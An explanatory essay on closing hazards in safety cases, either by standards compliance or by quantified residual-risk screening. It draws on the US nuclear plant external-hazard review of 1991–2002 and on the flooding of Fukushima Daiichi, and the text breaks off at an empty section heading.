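# Screening Hazards by Standards Compliance and by Quantified Residual Risk in Safety Cases

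## Two ways to close a hazard in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies that run nuclear plants, railways, oil platforms and military aircraft write safety cases, and developers of automated vehicles and AI models have started to as well.

A safety case has to address many possible hazards. *Screening and Prioritization of External Hazards*, a guide from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research body for the power industry, starts from about 68 hazards that could reach a nuclear plant from outside, about 50 of them natural. Studying the risk of every one in detail would be impractical, so analysts first screen out the hazards they can, removing them from further analysis and recording the reason for each.

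A safety case can close a hazard by showing that the design meets a recognised standard for it (standards-based screening). Alternatively, the analyst can estimate how often the hazard occurs, assume a deliberately pessimistic outcome, and show that the residual risk is too small to matter. How much trust compliance deserves, especially for AI systems, whose standards are new, depends on what each method assumes.

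### Who writes the case and who judges it

Safety cases arose partly as a reaction against pure compliance. Under the older European approach, regulators wrote codes and operators claimed safety by satisfying them. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, links the change to disasters such as the Piper Alpha oil platform fire and the Clapham rail crash. He adds that some safety standards were in place in both cases, but the designers and operators had failed to show that they had thought about safety systematically. Regulators responded by requiring operators to argue for the safety of their own systems. Standards-based screening reintroduces compliance into that argument for individual hazards.

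In Britain, nobody may operate a nuclear installation without a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* cites a standard licence condition that obliges the operator to produce an adequate safety case, and ONR's inspectors judge whether it is adequate. *Safety cases*, ONR's June 2026 guide for inspectors, says the operator owns the case, is its main user, and must understand the work even where contractors did it. American applicants instead submit a "safety analysis report", which the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) review. A safety case can have other readers too. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from SCSC, a British club of safety engineers, counts certification bodies, customers and members of the public among the people with a stake in such a case.

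Someone independent needs to judge a safety case because its author usually wants it to pass. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) cites the loss of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated the loss, called the aircraft's safety case "essentially a 'paperwork' exercise" and found that it had missed the key dangers. Hawkins's method includes a separate stage for independent review, which can happen several times as the case develops.

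### Five terms

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm" in its vocabulary entry *hazard* (2013). A flood, a software fault and a dangerous capability of an AI model are all hazards. IEC (2013) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Residual risk is the risk that remains once protective measures are in place. The typical safety case report that Kelly outlines compares each hazard's residual risk with a criterion of acceptable risk.

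Here, "standard" means any published set of requirements written by someone other than the designer, such as a building code, a regulation or a regulator's review criteria. It need not be binding. The NRC's *Standard Review Plan* (1996), the manual its staff use to review reactor applications, carries a notice that compliance is not required. Yet *Procedural and Submittal Guidance for the Individual Plant Examination of External Events* (Chen, Chokshi and colleagues, 1991), the guidance for an American review that ran from 1991 to 2002, allowed a plant to close a wind or flood hazard largely by meeting the plan's 1975 edition.

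The design basis is the severity of a hazard, such as a wind speed or a flood height, that the designers set out to withstand. For reactors the NRC ties it to history: designers must give appropriate consideration to the most severe natural phenomena on record for the site and its surroundings. (How severe that is depends a good deal on how long people have kept records there.)

### The arguments and their premises

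Written out in full, standards-based screening runs like this:

1. The standard covers this hazard, for this kind of system in this kind of place.
2. The design meets the standard.
3. Meeting the standard makes the risk from this hazard acceptable.
4. So the risk is acceptable, and the analysis can stop.

Most of the visible work goes into the second premise. Engineers check drawings and calculations against the standard's clauses, and inspectors check on site whether the plant matches the drawings. The safety case usually contains no defence of the third premise, because the people who wrote the standard are supposed to have supplied one. Kelly describes prescriptive requirements as "a third party expression of a high-level safety argument", which seems right. The standard's writers made that argument, or should have, about systems in general and possibly decades ago.

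A careful regulator attaches its conditions to the first premise. Some radiation work on nuclear sites is much like work in hospitals and universities. ONR says that meeting the ordinary radiation and workplace safety regulations is usually enough to count as an adequate safety case for such work, provided that there is no significant impact on nuclear safety. This condition limits the compliance argument to the situations the regulations were written for.

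Quantified screening has different premises:

1. The hazard frequency, meaning how often per year a hazard of at least a given severity occurs, is known, or is at least no higher than a stated figure.
2. The scenario that the analyst assumes is at least as bad as what would really happen.
3. The resulting risk falls below a screening threshold, and the threshold marks a risk small enough to ignore.
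4. So the analysis can stop.

The calculation is one multiplication:

$$\text{risk per year} = \text{hazard frequency} \times P(\text{bad outcome} \mid \text{hazard})$$

For a reactor, the bad outcome is usually core damage. The probability on the right is then the conditional core damage probability, and the product is the hazard's contribution to the core damage frequency, the expected number of core damage events per reactor per year. EPRI gives a threshold of 10⁻⁶ per year for this contribution. It also accepts a hazard frequency below 10⁻⁵ per year with a conditional probability below 0.1, since those limits multiply to 10⁻⁶.

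Analysts rarely know the conditional probability well, so they replace it with a pessimistic value. This is a bounding analysis, a calculation meant to give a risk no lower than the true one. It saves work. Chen and colleagues ask only for enough detail to demonstrate the point, and if the risk is small enough even assuming that everything fails, analysts don't have to model how things fail.

### The number inside a standard

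A little more mathematics brings the two arguments closer together. Hazards come in all severities. Let $H(x)$ be the frequency per year of a hazard of severity $x$ or worse, and let $F(x)$ be the probability that severity $x$ causes the bad outcome. The total risk adds up the contributions from every severity, and one can split the sum at the design basis $d$:

$$R = \int_0^{d} F(x)\,|H'(x)|\,dx \;+\; \int_d^{\infty} F(x)\,|H'(x)|\,dx$$

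If the design does its job, $F(x)$ is close to zero below $d$ and the first term nearly vanishes. The second term cannot exceed $H(d)$, because $F(x)$ is never more than 1. So for a compliant design

$$R \lesssim H(d).$$

Compliance therefore implies a limit on the risk, which is the frequency with which natural events exceed the severity chosen for the standard. Whether that limit is adequate depends on the severity chosen. For wind at American reactors, the limit was very strict. According to Chen and colleagues, the tornadoes that dominate the design criteria have an annual frequency of exceedance of about 10⁻⁷. The items for review in NRC's *Standard Review Plan Section 3.3.1 Wind Loadings* include the design wind speed "and its recurrence interval", so the frequency is in the standard, but a safety case that records only "meets the criteria" omits it.

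### An invented example: two village halls

Suppose a council owns two halls on the same windy coast. All the figures here are made up, including those from the wind code. The council has decided it can ignore a hazard if the chance of a collapse with people inside is below 1 in 10,000 per year.

A new hall meets the wind code, which requires buildings to withstand winds of 50 metres per second. The council's engineer files the compliance certificate and closes the wind hazard with an entry that gives no frequency or probability.

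The old hall predates the code. A surveyor judges it sound up to 45 metres per second. From 60 years of readings at a nearby weather station the engineer estimates that the wind reaches that speed once in 500 years, or 0.002 times a year. She does not try to work out which parts of the roof would go first, and assumes total collapse every time. People use the hall for about seven hours a week, roughly 4% of the time. So

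$$0.002 \times 1 \times 0.04 = 0.00008 \text{ per year},$$

or 0.8 in 10,000, and she closes this hazard too, though not by much.

The certificate also rests on a probability, which the code's committee chose. The committee set the design speed at 50 metres per second because it took that to be the wind that comes once in 1,000 years. If the engineer assessed the new hall as harshly as the old one, assuming certain collapse above the design speed and people inside 4% of the time, she would get a risk of 0.001 × 1 × 0.04 = 0.00004 per year, half the old hall's figure. The true risk is probably much lower, because real buildings tend to have some strength in reserve.

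The old hall's calculation has weaknesses too. The engineer assumed total collapse, which is the worst case for the building, but she may have been too optimistic about the villagers, who might shelter in the hall when a storm is coming. In that case the 4% should be near 100%, and the risk is 0.002 per year, twenty times the threshold. Readers could not tell this from the word "bounding" on the cover of her report. The once-in-500-years figure is also uncertain, because sixty years of readings cannot directly show how often such a rare event happens. If the right figure is once in 250 years, the result doubles to 0.00016 and the old hall fails the test.

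The same two mistakes affect the new hall, but they are harder to notice. The hall's certificate would still be valid if the hall were used as a storm shelter, although the risk could then be as high as 0.001 per year, ten times what the council accepts. The certificate would also still be valid if storms became twice as frequent.

The calculation's assumptions are written down, so a reviewer can challenge them. I don't think this alone makes it the better method, because the comparison should also account for the committee that wrote the code.

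A standards committee may have studied thousands of damaged roofs, while the engineer has one surveyor's opinion. The committee also has no stake in whether this hall passes.

Regulators have seen both problems in practice. ONR's list of symptoms of a poor safety case includes unrealistic frequency claims, neglect of hazards that occur together, and probabilistic analysis used to justify doing nothing without mentioning its limitations. EPRI warns that even rough figures for frequency and conditional probability may not be readily available. It also advises a lower threshold where there is a "cliff edge", a point just past the design margin where the consequences suddenly become much worse, such as when water flows over a flood wall. Slightly underestimating the flood height near that point can make a disastrous flood appear harmless.

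A weakness of relying on compliance is that a design meets a particular edition of a standard, which becomes outdated. Many of the American reactors now running were licensed before the 1975 review plan existed, so NRC's *Evaluation of Natural Hazards other than Seismic and Flooding* examined whether newer guidance on wind and snow called for further action at plants licensed earlier. In Britain, ONR expects operators to compare each facility with current standards in a periodic review, normally at least every ten years.

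### Other reasons for dropping a hazard

Analysts also screen out hazards on grounds that involve neither a standard nor a calculation, and it is easy to confuse these with compliance. EPRI accepts any one of four:

- The hazard cannot occur at the site. A tsunami cannot reach a plant in the middle of a continent.
- It develops so slowly that people can, with high confidence, finish protective actions before it affects the plant.
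- Another hazard for which the plant already has a design bounds it, so that its worst credible intensity brings nothing new.
- It cannot damage any equipment that the plant needs for a safe shutdown, even at its worst credible intensity.

Chen and colleagues give examples of such reasoning. Most American plants are too far from active volcanoes for any effect to be expected. Extreme heat reduces how much waste heat a plant's cooling water can carry away, but slowly enough for operators to cut power or shut down. Lightning mostly knocks out the outside power supply, which a separate study of each plant was already examining. They dismiss meteorites because a strike has a probability below 10⁻⁹. This is quantified screening with the second factor left out, because a hazard that rare can be dismissed whatever its effects would be.

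The guidance screens out forest fires partly because cleared land usually keeps them off the site, which is a fact about the place. But it screens out some of their remaining effects, such as smoke that forces the plant to shut its ventilation, because the original licence review had already checked them against "sufficiently conservative criteria". This second reason relies on standards compliance, so it is only as good as those criteria.

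The grounds for closing a hazard differ in what discovery would overturn them. "Cannot occur here" fails if somebody finds an old tsunami deposit on the site, regardless of any standard. "Meets the standard" can fail without any change to the site or the design, if the storm specified in the standard turns out to be too mild. "Bounded by a hazard already designed for" falls between the two. The comparison between the hazards may be sound, but the conclusion also depends on the design basis for the larger one. If that design basis is too low, every hazard that analysts dropped by comparison with it must be reconsidered too.

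## American nuclear plants: winds, floods and nearby accidents, 1991 to 2002

In June 1991 the NRC asked every company licensed to run or build an American power reactor to look for vulnerabilities to earthquakes, fires, storms, floods and nearby accidents. This review, the Individual Plant Examination of External Events (IPEEE), ended with a final report in April 2002. For several of these hazards, the companies could choose between standards-based and quantified screening. Their submittals therefore show which method engineers prefer when a regulator accepts both, and what goes wrong with each.

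The NRC started the review even though its commissioners had concluded in 1985 that existing plants posed no undue risk to the public. Risk analyses of individual plants kept revealing weak points that were cheap to fix, and engineers who walked through plants to check for earthquake damage found badly anchored equipment at almost every one. In the NRC's *Individual Plant Examination of External Events (IPEEE) for Severe Accident Vulnerabilities* (1991), the letter that launched the review, the staff expected the work to cost no more than about a million dollars per plant on average. They wanted knowledge and improvements more than numbers. The accompanying guidance, by Chen and colleagues, did not require any company to estimate a core damage frequency, which allowed standards-based screening.

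### The steps

For winds, floods, and accidents on transport routes or at nearby facilities, Chen and colleagues recommended a sequence in which each step generally takes more work than the one before:

1. Review the hazard data for the site and the basis on which the NRC licensed the plant.
2. Identify significant changes since then, such as new industrial or military facilities within five miles, or new stores of hazardous material on the site.
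3. Determine whether the design meets the criteria of the 1975 Standard Review Plan, and walk round the plant to confirm it.
4. If the design does not meet them, show that the hazard exceeds the original design basis less often than 10⁻⁵ per year, with a conditional core damage probability below 0.1.
5. Or show by a bounding analysis that the hazard's contribution to core damage frequency is below 10⁻⁶ per year.
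6. Or carry out a full probabilistic risk assessment, which models how often each severity occurs, which structures and equipment then fail, and which combinations of failures damage the core.

If a plant passed the third step, it needed no further analysis for that hazard. Otherwise, its analysts could go straight to whichever later step looked most promising.

Passing the third step could take a lot of work, because about twenty sections of the Plan bear on these hazards, including separate ones for river floods, dam failures, storm surges, tsunamis, ice, wind loads, tornado loads and aircraft. NRC's *Standard Review Plan Section 2.4.2 Floods* alone covers past floods at the site and in its region, each kind of event that could cause a flood, combinations of those events, and intense local rain. The walk round the plant focused on outdoor equipment, stored hazardous materials and new developments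 outside the fence.

A plant that met the Plan had much less to report, though. NRC asked it for the result of the design comparison and the general information that every plant supplied. A company that did a full risk assessment also had to submit its event trees (diagrams of how an accident could unfold), each important accident sequence, its assumptions about what operators would do, and its sources of uncertainty. So compliance usually cost less and gave reviewers less to check.

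Companies could not screen out earthquakes by showing that a plant met the standards. Chen and colleagues explain that larger earthquakes than anticipated, and new hypotheses about their causes, suggested that the hazard at a plant might be quite different from what its designers had envisaged. Seismic design requirements also varied widely between plants. Companies therefore had to do a seismic risk assessment or check the plant against a specified earthquake, which at most sites was stronger than the design-basis earthquake. The staff thus did not allow screening by standards compliance where they doubted the severity assumed in the design. That seems the right principle, but it helps only if they had good reason to trust the severities assumed for winds and floods.

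### Why meeting the Plan counted as low risk

In the guidance, Chen and colleagues judge that a hazard contributes less than 10⁻⁶ per year to core damage frequency if the plant conforms to the Plan and the walk reveals no weakness missing from the original analysis. Standards-based screening usually leaves this premise unstated. The support for it varies by hazard.

The support is good for wind. Tornadoes stronger than those in the design criteria occur about 10⁻⁷ times per year, so even if every one destroyed the core, the risk would be a tenth of the risk criterion.

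For floods, Chen and colleagues judge that the frequency of a flood worse than the design basis is below 10⁻⁵ per year, and that the probability of core damage in a design basis flood is below 0.1. Multiplying these limits gives 10⁻⁶ per year, so the argument has no margin unless the true values are lower. Their source for the first figure is a 1985 NRC memorandum about a presentation to the agency's advisory committee. The figure excludes floods caused by the failure of upstream dams, although the Plan has a section on dam failures.

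The multiplication has a further problem. Take $H$, $F$ and $d$ as defined earlier, with flood height as the severity $x$. If higher floods are at least as damaging as lower ones, then floods above the design basis contribute

$$\int_d^{\infty} F(x)\,|H'(x)|\,dx \;\ge\; F(d)\,H(d).$$

The guidance uses the right-hand side, which is the damage probability at the design flood times the frequency of anything worse. That is a lower limit on what those floods contribute, when the argument needs an upper one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the floods above the design level rise high enough to make core damage certain, and the other half cause it with probability 0.1. At a frequency of 10⁻⁵ the risk is then

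$$10^{-5} \times (0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.1) = 5.5 \times 10^{-6} \text{ per year},$$

more than five times the criterion. The safe upper limit on the contribution from these floods is $H(d)$ itself, 10⁻⁵. Plants whose design floods are much rarer than that have nothing to worry about here, but the guidance does not show how many there are.

The rainfall figures behind the Plan were also out of date. The National Weather Service had published new estimates of the heaviest possible rain, with higher intensities over shorter periods and smaller areas. Such rain could flood the site more deeply and load flat roofs more heavily than the designers had allowed for. Chen and colleagues therefore asked companies to assess the new rainfall separately, even though the third step still used the 1975 criteria. This sensible correction was possible because someone had noticed the change in the estimates.

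Under the Plan, the accidents at nearby facilities considered in the design should recur less often than 10⁻⁶ per year, or a bounding analysis should have shown that they cannot affect the plant. But the frequency estimate is based on conditions near the plant at the time it was made. One company discovered during the review that ships were carrying explosives along a nearby waterway, and arranged with the US Coast Guard to stop the shipments. NRC's *High Winds, Floods, and Other External Events*, a chapter of the final report, warns that a firm could reroute hazardous cargo or build a new chemical store without the plant's safety staff knowing.

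These arguments all concern events beyond the design basis. They also depend on lesser events doing almost no harm, which is true only if the doors, seals, drains and roofs work as designed. The walk round the plant was meant to check that they do.

### What the companies submitted

The NRC received 70 submittals, some of which covered several reactors at one site. NRC counted the methods by topic:

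| Topic | Conformance with the Plan | Risk or bounding analysis | Hazard frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| High winds in general | 55 | 13 | 2 |
| Tornadoes | 51 | 17 | 2 |
| Debris thrown by tornadoes | 56 | 12 | 2 |
| Floods | 58 | 12 | 0 |
| Chemical releases | 57 | 10 | 3 |
| Hydrogen explosions | 59 | 8 | 3 |
| Aircraft crashes | 58 | 8 | 4 |
| Other events | 60 | 7 | 3 |

About 80% of the entries are for conformance, though a few of those plants used the 1981 edition of the Plan instead. Very few plants relied on hazard frequency. NRC describes that option as the 10⁻⁵ test and omits the conditional probability of 0.1 that the 1991 guidance attached to it. Without that condition, a hazard could pass while contributing ten times the core damage criterion.

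Seventeen submittals gave a core damage frequency for high winds, ranging from less than 2×10⁻⁷ to 6×10⁻⁵ per year. The highest was sixty times the screening criterion. In the typical accident, a storm cuts the plant off from the power grid and its emergency generators then fail for unrelated reasons. Twelve submittals gave a frequency for floods, ranging from about 2×10⁻⁸ to 7×10⁻⁶ per year.

NRC reports inconsistent results for accidents involving transport and nearby facilities. It states in one passage that every submittal fell below the criterion, but its summary lists the South Texas plant at 8×10⁻⁶ for a chemical release from a neighbouring facility.

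These ranges show how much risk could be missed if a plant were wrongly judged to pass the third step. They don't test the claim that conforming plants stay below 10⁻⁶, because a plant that conformed did not have to calculate anything. Earlier risk analyses also indicate how large the missed risk could be. Chen and colleagues list floods at 4.6×10⁻⁵ per year and winds at 2.4×10⁻⁵ for Turkey Point in Florida, winds at 4.3×10⁻⁵ for Indian Point 2 in New York, and floods at 5×10⁻⁵ for Cooper in Nebraska.

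According to NRC's *Perspectives Gained From the Individual Plant Examination of External Events (IPEEE) Program*, the reviewers only assessed whether each company's process was capable of finding serious weaknesses, and did not try to verify the results. A direct test would have been to do the full analysis on some conforming plants anyway.

### No vulnerabilities, 64 improvements

In the 70 submittals, no company declared a vulnerability to winds, floods or the other hazards in this group. This offers limited reassurance, because each company chose its own definition of vulnerability. NRC had asked them to explain their definitions and had said that the criteria for reporting an accident sequence were not a threshold for vulnerability. A company could therefore report an accident frequency of 6×10⁻⁵ per year from wind without declaring a vulnerability.

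The improvements are more informative. In 34 of the submittals, companies reported a total of 64 that they had made or were considering. NRC cautions that the number carried out is probably somewhat lower. Half concerned floods, 17 winds, 5 transport or nearby facilities, and 10 the remaining hazards. Many were cheap:

- Companies sealed underground cable conduits, put weather stripping on doors, inspected roof drains more often and cut openings in parapets so that rainwater could run off.
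- Against wind, they added shields to stop flying debris and strengthened the exhaust stacks of emergency generators. One company strengthened the stacks of a neighbouring fossil-fuel plant, which could have fallen on the reactor's buildings.

The walks contributed to this. Engineers found two conduits through which floodwater could enter critical structures, doors that were not watertight, and a roof over a spent fuel cooling pool that could collect more rainwater than it was designed to carry. NRC does not say which screening method the improved plants had used. But there were 32 flood improvements and only 12 flood risk analyses, so many of the improvements probably came from plants that had closed the hazard by conformance. If so, much of what the third step achieved came from the walk, and checking conformance on paper would have missed these defects.

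The only estimate of how much an improvement reduced risk comes from the Salem plant in New Jersey. The company improved the seals around doors between two buildings, one of which held safety equipment. It reported that this cut the contribution to core damage frequency from about 10⁻⁴ per year to about 10⁻⁷.

The first of those figures is a hundred times the screening criterion. If Salem's design flood was as rare as the guidance assumed for plants that met the Plan, floods above the design level could have contributed at most 10⁻⁵, so at least nine-tenths of the risk came from floods the plant was supposed to withstand. Even a perfectly chosen design flood would have made little difference, because the water would have come in through the seals.

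### Snow and lightning at Haddam Neck

The company that ran Haddam Neck, a reactor in Connecticut, quantified two hazards that most others dismissed. It found that the roofs of the screen house, the service building and the primary auxiliary building could bear little more than the snow load expected once in 100 years.

If a roof collapses at about that load, the frequency of collapse is roughly 0.01 per year, which fails the frequency test of 10⁻⁵ by a factor of a thousand. The crudest bounding analysis assumes that every collapse damages the core, so it also gives 0.01 per year, ten thousand times the criterion for core damage. The company therefore had to consider what happens after a collapse. For the core to be damaged, the falling roof would have to break critical equipment, and several other pieces of equipment would have to fail at random.

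The company's result for snow and ice was 7×10⁻⁶ per year. Dividing by the assumed collapse frequency gives the conditional core damage probability that the result implies:

$$\frac{7\times10^{-6}}{0.01} = 7\times10^{-4},$$

or about 1 in 1,400. If the roofs were somewhat stronger and collapsed only once in 500 years, the implied probability would be 1 in 290. Either way, the result depends heavily on the other equipment working in the middle of a severe snowstorm. If that equipment were ten times less reliable than the company assumed, the total would be 7×10⁻⁵, more than any plant in the review reported for wind.

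The figure for lightning was slightly higher, at 8×10⁻⁶ per year. The company assumed that a strike would cut off outside power and that further random failures would follow. Chen and colleagues had left this effect to a separate study of each plant, so the figure may include some risk that the company had already counted in that study.

The guidance is harder to defend on snow. Chen and colleagues excused companies from reviewing severe winter storms because such storms had cut off outside power, and the separate study would cover that loss. This reasoning leaves out roof collapse. Haddam Neck's roofs might well have failed the Plan's criteria, but companies did not have to apply the steps to snow, and some submittals contained no analysis of such hazards.

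Both results exceeded the screening criterion. The NRC nevertheless concluded that neither was a vulnerability, because each made up a small fraction of the plant's total core damage frequency. That comparison is useful for deciding which problem to fix first, but it is a poor reason for accepting a risk, because the same risk makes up a smaller fraction of the total at a plant that is worse overall. The company had made pessimistic assumptions, so the true figures were probably lower, but the NRC never confirmed this. Haddam Neck shut down permanently after sending in its submittal, and the staff suspended their review.

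### The errors that reviewers found

Reviewers did find mistakes elsewhere. One company had screened out winds of 108 to 125 miles per hour, but further analysis showed that they could cause a station blackout, in which a plant loses both outside power and its emergency AC supply. The plant's estimated core damage frequency from wind rose from 2×10⁻⁶ to 8×10⁻⁶ per year, with three-quarters of the new total coming from the winds initially screened out.

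A few flood analyses had the cliff edge that EPRI warns about. In each case, the company had estimated how often floods would reach the level at which damage begins, and had screened the hazard out. But NRC found that a slight change in that level, perhaps a few inches, changed the estimated frequency so much that the hazard no longer met the screening criterion. Estimates of flood frequency at a particular site are rarely accurate to within a few inches, so these results should not have been enough to screen the hazard out.

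Some companies also relied on barriers that workers would put up as the water rose. One counted on sandbags up to nine feet high, and others on logs or concrete beams. The companies did not discuss in their submittals whether anyone had tested these measures.

Many companies had already estimated the probability of core damage after an ordinary loss of outside power, and they reused that estimate for storms and floods. But a storm that brings down power lines may also damage exposed equipment on the site. The NRC accepts that some of the resulting core damage frequencies may therefore have been too low.

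Nevertheless, the reviewers judged that the borrowed probabilities had not led to underestimates large enough to hide a vulnerability. They had some grounds for confidence about floods in particular, because many companies had pessimistically assumed that the highest waves would arrive together with the highest water. Water also tends to rise slowly around these plants, so operators should have time to shut the reactor down.

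The sizes of the known errors also support the reviewers. The wind mistake changed the result by a factor of four. An estimate of 2×10⁻⁶ would have to be too low by a factor of thirty for the true figure to be 6×10⁻⁵, and even that did not count as a vulnerability. But the judgement was undemanding, because an error could put a plant well past the screening criterion without "masking a vulnerability" in the sense used here. Salem's leaking seals had produced a figure of 10⁻⁴, and the final report did not list them as a vulnerability.

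Nearly all of these errors come from the minority of submittals with calculations. This does not show that quantified screening was less reliable, because reviewers could question a wind speed or a sandbag wall when the company had written it down. For the other 80% or so, they had a statement that the design met the Plan, usually with few details of the walk round the plant. Most companies did not say who took part or what procedure they followed, and one said that its updated safety analysis report was a more reliable source than a walk. Since the walk was the main protection against defects like Salem's, this is probably the most serious gap in the review, and nobody knows how many errors it concealed. The NRC had plants reassess their flood hazards after the accident at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011.

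### The three criteria in the risk-analysis standard

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society (ANS) later adopted much the same scheme in their joint standard for probabilistic risk assessment. Part 6, on screening external hazards, keeps all three criteria of the 1991 guidance and their numerical limits. An analyst can drop a hazard if the plant meets the 1975 Standard Review Plan or a later revision, or if a conservative analysis shows that the hazard passes the frequency test or the core damage test. Designers of some newer reactors use much lower thresholds.

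So even in a standard for quantifying risk, conformance with the Plan can replace the calculation. This is easy to defend for tornadoes, because the design criteria are based on a figure of 10⁻⁷. An analyst who screens out a flood hazard this way needs better support than the 1991 guidance provides, such as a current estimate of how often floods exceed the site's design level and a recent inspection of the seals.

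## Fukushima Daiichi and the hazards reviewed again afterwards

A plant can meet its flood standard in full and still be unsafe if the design flood is too low. This happened at Fukushima Daiichi, a six-reactor plant on Japan's Pacific coast. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake sent a tsunami over the site. The plant lost electrical power and cooling, and the vessels of the three reactors that had been running failed.

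### The design height, 1966 to 2011

The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), based the plant's design height on a single tsunami, which a magnitude 9.5 earthquake in Chile sent across the Pacific in May 1960. At Onahama, a port 50 km south of the site, the water rose to 3.122 metres above the port's reference level. According to *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, a 2015 study by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), this height was in the 1966 permit for the first reactor and was still the licensed design basis in March 2011.

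The natural ground stood 30 to 35 metres above the same reference level. TEPCO dug it down to 10 metres for four of the reactors and 13 metres for the other two, mainly because a low site made it cheaper to pump in seawater for cooling. The seawater pumps stood at 4 metres.

The IAEA criticises the use of a few hundred years of local records to assess a hazard that designers usually want to define by an event expected about once in 10,000 years. International practice at the time was to compensate for short records by assuming an earthquake larger than any recorded and placing it at the point closest to the site. TEPCO did neither, and other Japanese companies worked the same way.

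In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a method for assessing tsunamis at nuclear plants, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Start from a standard list of places around Japan where earthquakes can cause tsunamis, based on past events.
2. Simulate many tsunamis from these places, varying the position, depth and angle of the fault to allow for uncertainty.
3. Check the simulations against historical records.
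4. Take the highest and lowest water levels at the site as the design tsunami, which should exceed every historical one there.

TEPCO ran 145 simulations and calculated a maximum tsunami height of 5.7 metres. The worst case was a slightly enlarged version of a 1938 earthquake off Fukushima. The company raised its seawater pumps in response, although the IAEA could not establish whether it had raised whole pumps or only their motors. Better seabed and tide data increased the estimate to 6.1 metres in 2009.

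The society's list had no tsunami source in the part of the Japan Trench facing the plant. The Pacific plate slides under Japan at the trench, but nobody had a record of a large earthquake in that stretch. Japan's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, however, thought that a magnitude 8.2 earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench. TEPCO used this assumption in a trial calculation in 2008 (the IAEA's summary dates the result to 2009). It took the details of the wave source from an 1896 earthquake further north and calculated tsunami heights of 9.3 metres at the pumps of the four lower reactors and 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site. A second trial, modelled on a tsunami in 869, gave about 9 metres, enough to flood the pumps but not the main buildings.

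The 2011 tsunami was 13.1 metres high, and the floodwater reached 15.5 metres. The ground had also sunk about 0.66 metres during the earthquake.

### What failed

TEPCO seems to have applied the civil engineers' method correctly, and the simulations worked. The IAEA concludes that the method could give suitably cautious tsunami heights if the analyst assumed the right earthquake in the right place. The problem was the input data that the standard prescribed. Its list of earthquake sources treated a gap in the records as a place where large earthquakes did not happen. The plant therefore met the standard even though its risk was not acceptable.

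The close match between 15.7 and 15.5 metres was probably partly luck. The 2011 earthquake was much larger than the one in the trial. It broke such a long stretch of seabed that several trains of waves started in different places, and some reached Fukushima Daiichi almost in step. The society's method did not explicitly account for this.

It is harder to say how far the people who compiled the list were to blame. Most Japanese scientists did not believe that the trench could produce a magnitude 9 earthquake. In 2007 the government's Central Disaster Management Council also declined to assume a large earthquake off Fukushima, because none was on record there. The IAEA argues that a magnitude above 9 was a reasonable assumption for Japan, because the same belt around the Pacific had produced earthquakes of magnitude 9.5 in Chile in 1960 and 9.2 in Alaska in 1964. The IAEA made this argument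 after the accident, but it doesn't depend on hindsight. TEPCO had taken its design height from the Chilean earthquake, but used that earthquake as a source of distant waves and not as evidence of what a similar trench nearby could do.

TEPCO's response to new evidence is easier to fault. By 2009 at the latest, it had a trial calculation in which water flooded the ground around its reactors. With other companies, it asked the civil engineering society to review its list of sources, and in August 2010 TEPCO set up a working group on protective measures. It did nothing to protect the plant in the meantime. One reason, the IAEA reports, was that the society's method was the applicable standard, which all the institutions involved had agreed on and other companies used. This reason is circular, because the trial calculation had cast doubt on the standard.

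The regulator at the time, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, considered the society's method adequate but never formally asked for a reassessment, and TEPCO never formally submitted one. The estimated tsunami height had nearly doubled in 2002 without a change to the licence. Japanese reports from before the accident say that the regulator had no authority to change the design basis of a licensed plant. No rule required regular reassessment of the site. A check against new earthquake guidelines was under way, but the tsunami part was not due until 2016.

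Quantified screening might not have done better. In 2006 TEPCO presented a trial probabilistic analysis that put the frequency of a tsunami above 10 metres at between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ per year, though the company did not regard this as the actual frequency. An analyst who applied the American criteria to this estimate would have screened out the hazard on the frequency test alone. If the analyst had also assumed that such a flood always damages the core, the core damage frequency would have equalled the tsunami frequency, which was at or above the limit, and the hazard would not have been screened out.

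The estimate was probably much too low. At 10⁻⁵ per year, the chance of such a tsunami during the plant's roughly 40 years of operation would have been about 1 in 2,500.

### Cliff edges

The shaking on 11 March also exceeded what the engineers had planned for, but it had much less effect. At Unit 2, the peak acceleration in one direction was about a quarter higher than the value TEPCO had recalculated in 2008, and the peaks at two other reactors exceeded their recalculated values by less. The IAEA nevertheless accepts that the shaking did not seriously affect safety. Japanese engineers had used several methods to design for earthquakes and adopted the most demanding result, which left strength in reserve.

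Flooding tends to have a cliff-edge effect, meaning that water slightly above the design height can disable many safeguards at once. A pump runs normally while the water is just below its motor, but may stop when the water is slightly higher. The spare pump usually stands at the same level, so it stops too.

At Fukushima Daiichi the first cliff edge was close to the design height, because the seawater pumps stood less than a metre above that height until TEPCO raised them. The 2011 tsunami disabled these pumps, and the emergency generators that relied on them for cooling failed immediately afterwards. Two of the reactors also lost direct current (battery) power, so the operators could not tell what state the safety systems were in.

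With a cliff edge, the probability of the bad outcome, $F(x)$, jumps from about 0 to about 1 at some severity $c$. The risk is then roughly the frequency of reaching that point:

$$R \approx H(c).$$

Compliance guarantees only that $c$ is at least as high as the design basis $d$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the design flood is 6 metres, that floods this high or higher come with a frequency of 10⁻⁴ per year, and that the frequency falls tenfold for every 2 metres above that. If a plant has its vital equipment at 6.1 metres, its risk is

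$$10^{-4} \times 10^{-0.1/2} \approx 9\times10^{-5} \text{ per year}.$$

If the equipment is at 10 metres, the risk is 10⁻⁶ per year. Both plants meet the same standard, but one has about ninety times the risk of the other.

The Onagawa plant is about 120 km north of Fukushima Daiichi. The design tsunami for its first reactor was 2 to 3 metres, no higher than Fukushima's, and both figures came from historical records. But Onagawa's owner built the plant on ground at 14.8 metres. The 2011 tsunami reached 13.8 metres there, slightly more than the 13.6 metres that the civil engineers' method had given in 2002, and the reactors shut down safely. A reviewer told only that each plant met its original design basis would not have known the height of the ground, which explains much of the difference in outcome.

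### The American review of winds, snow and other hazards

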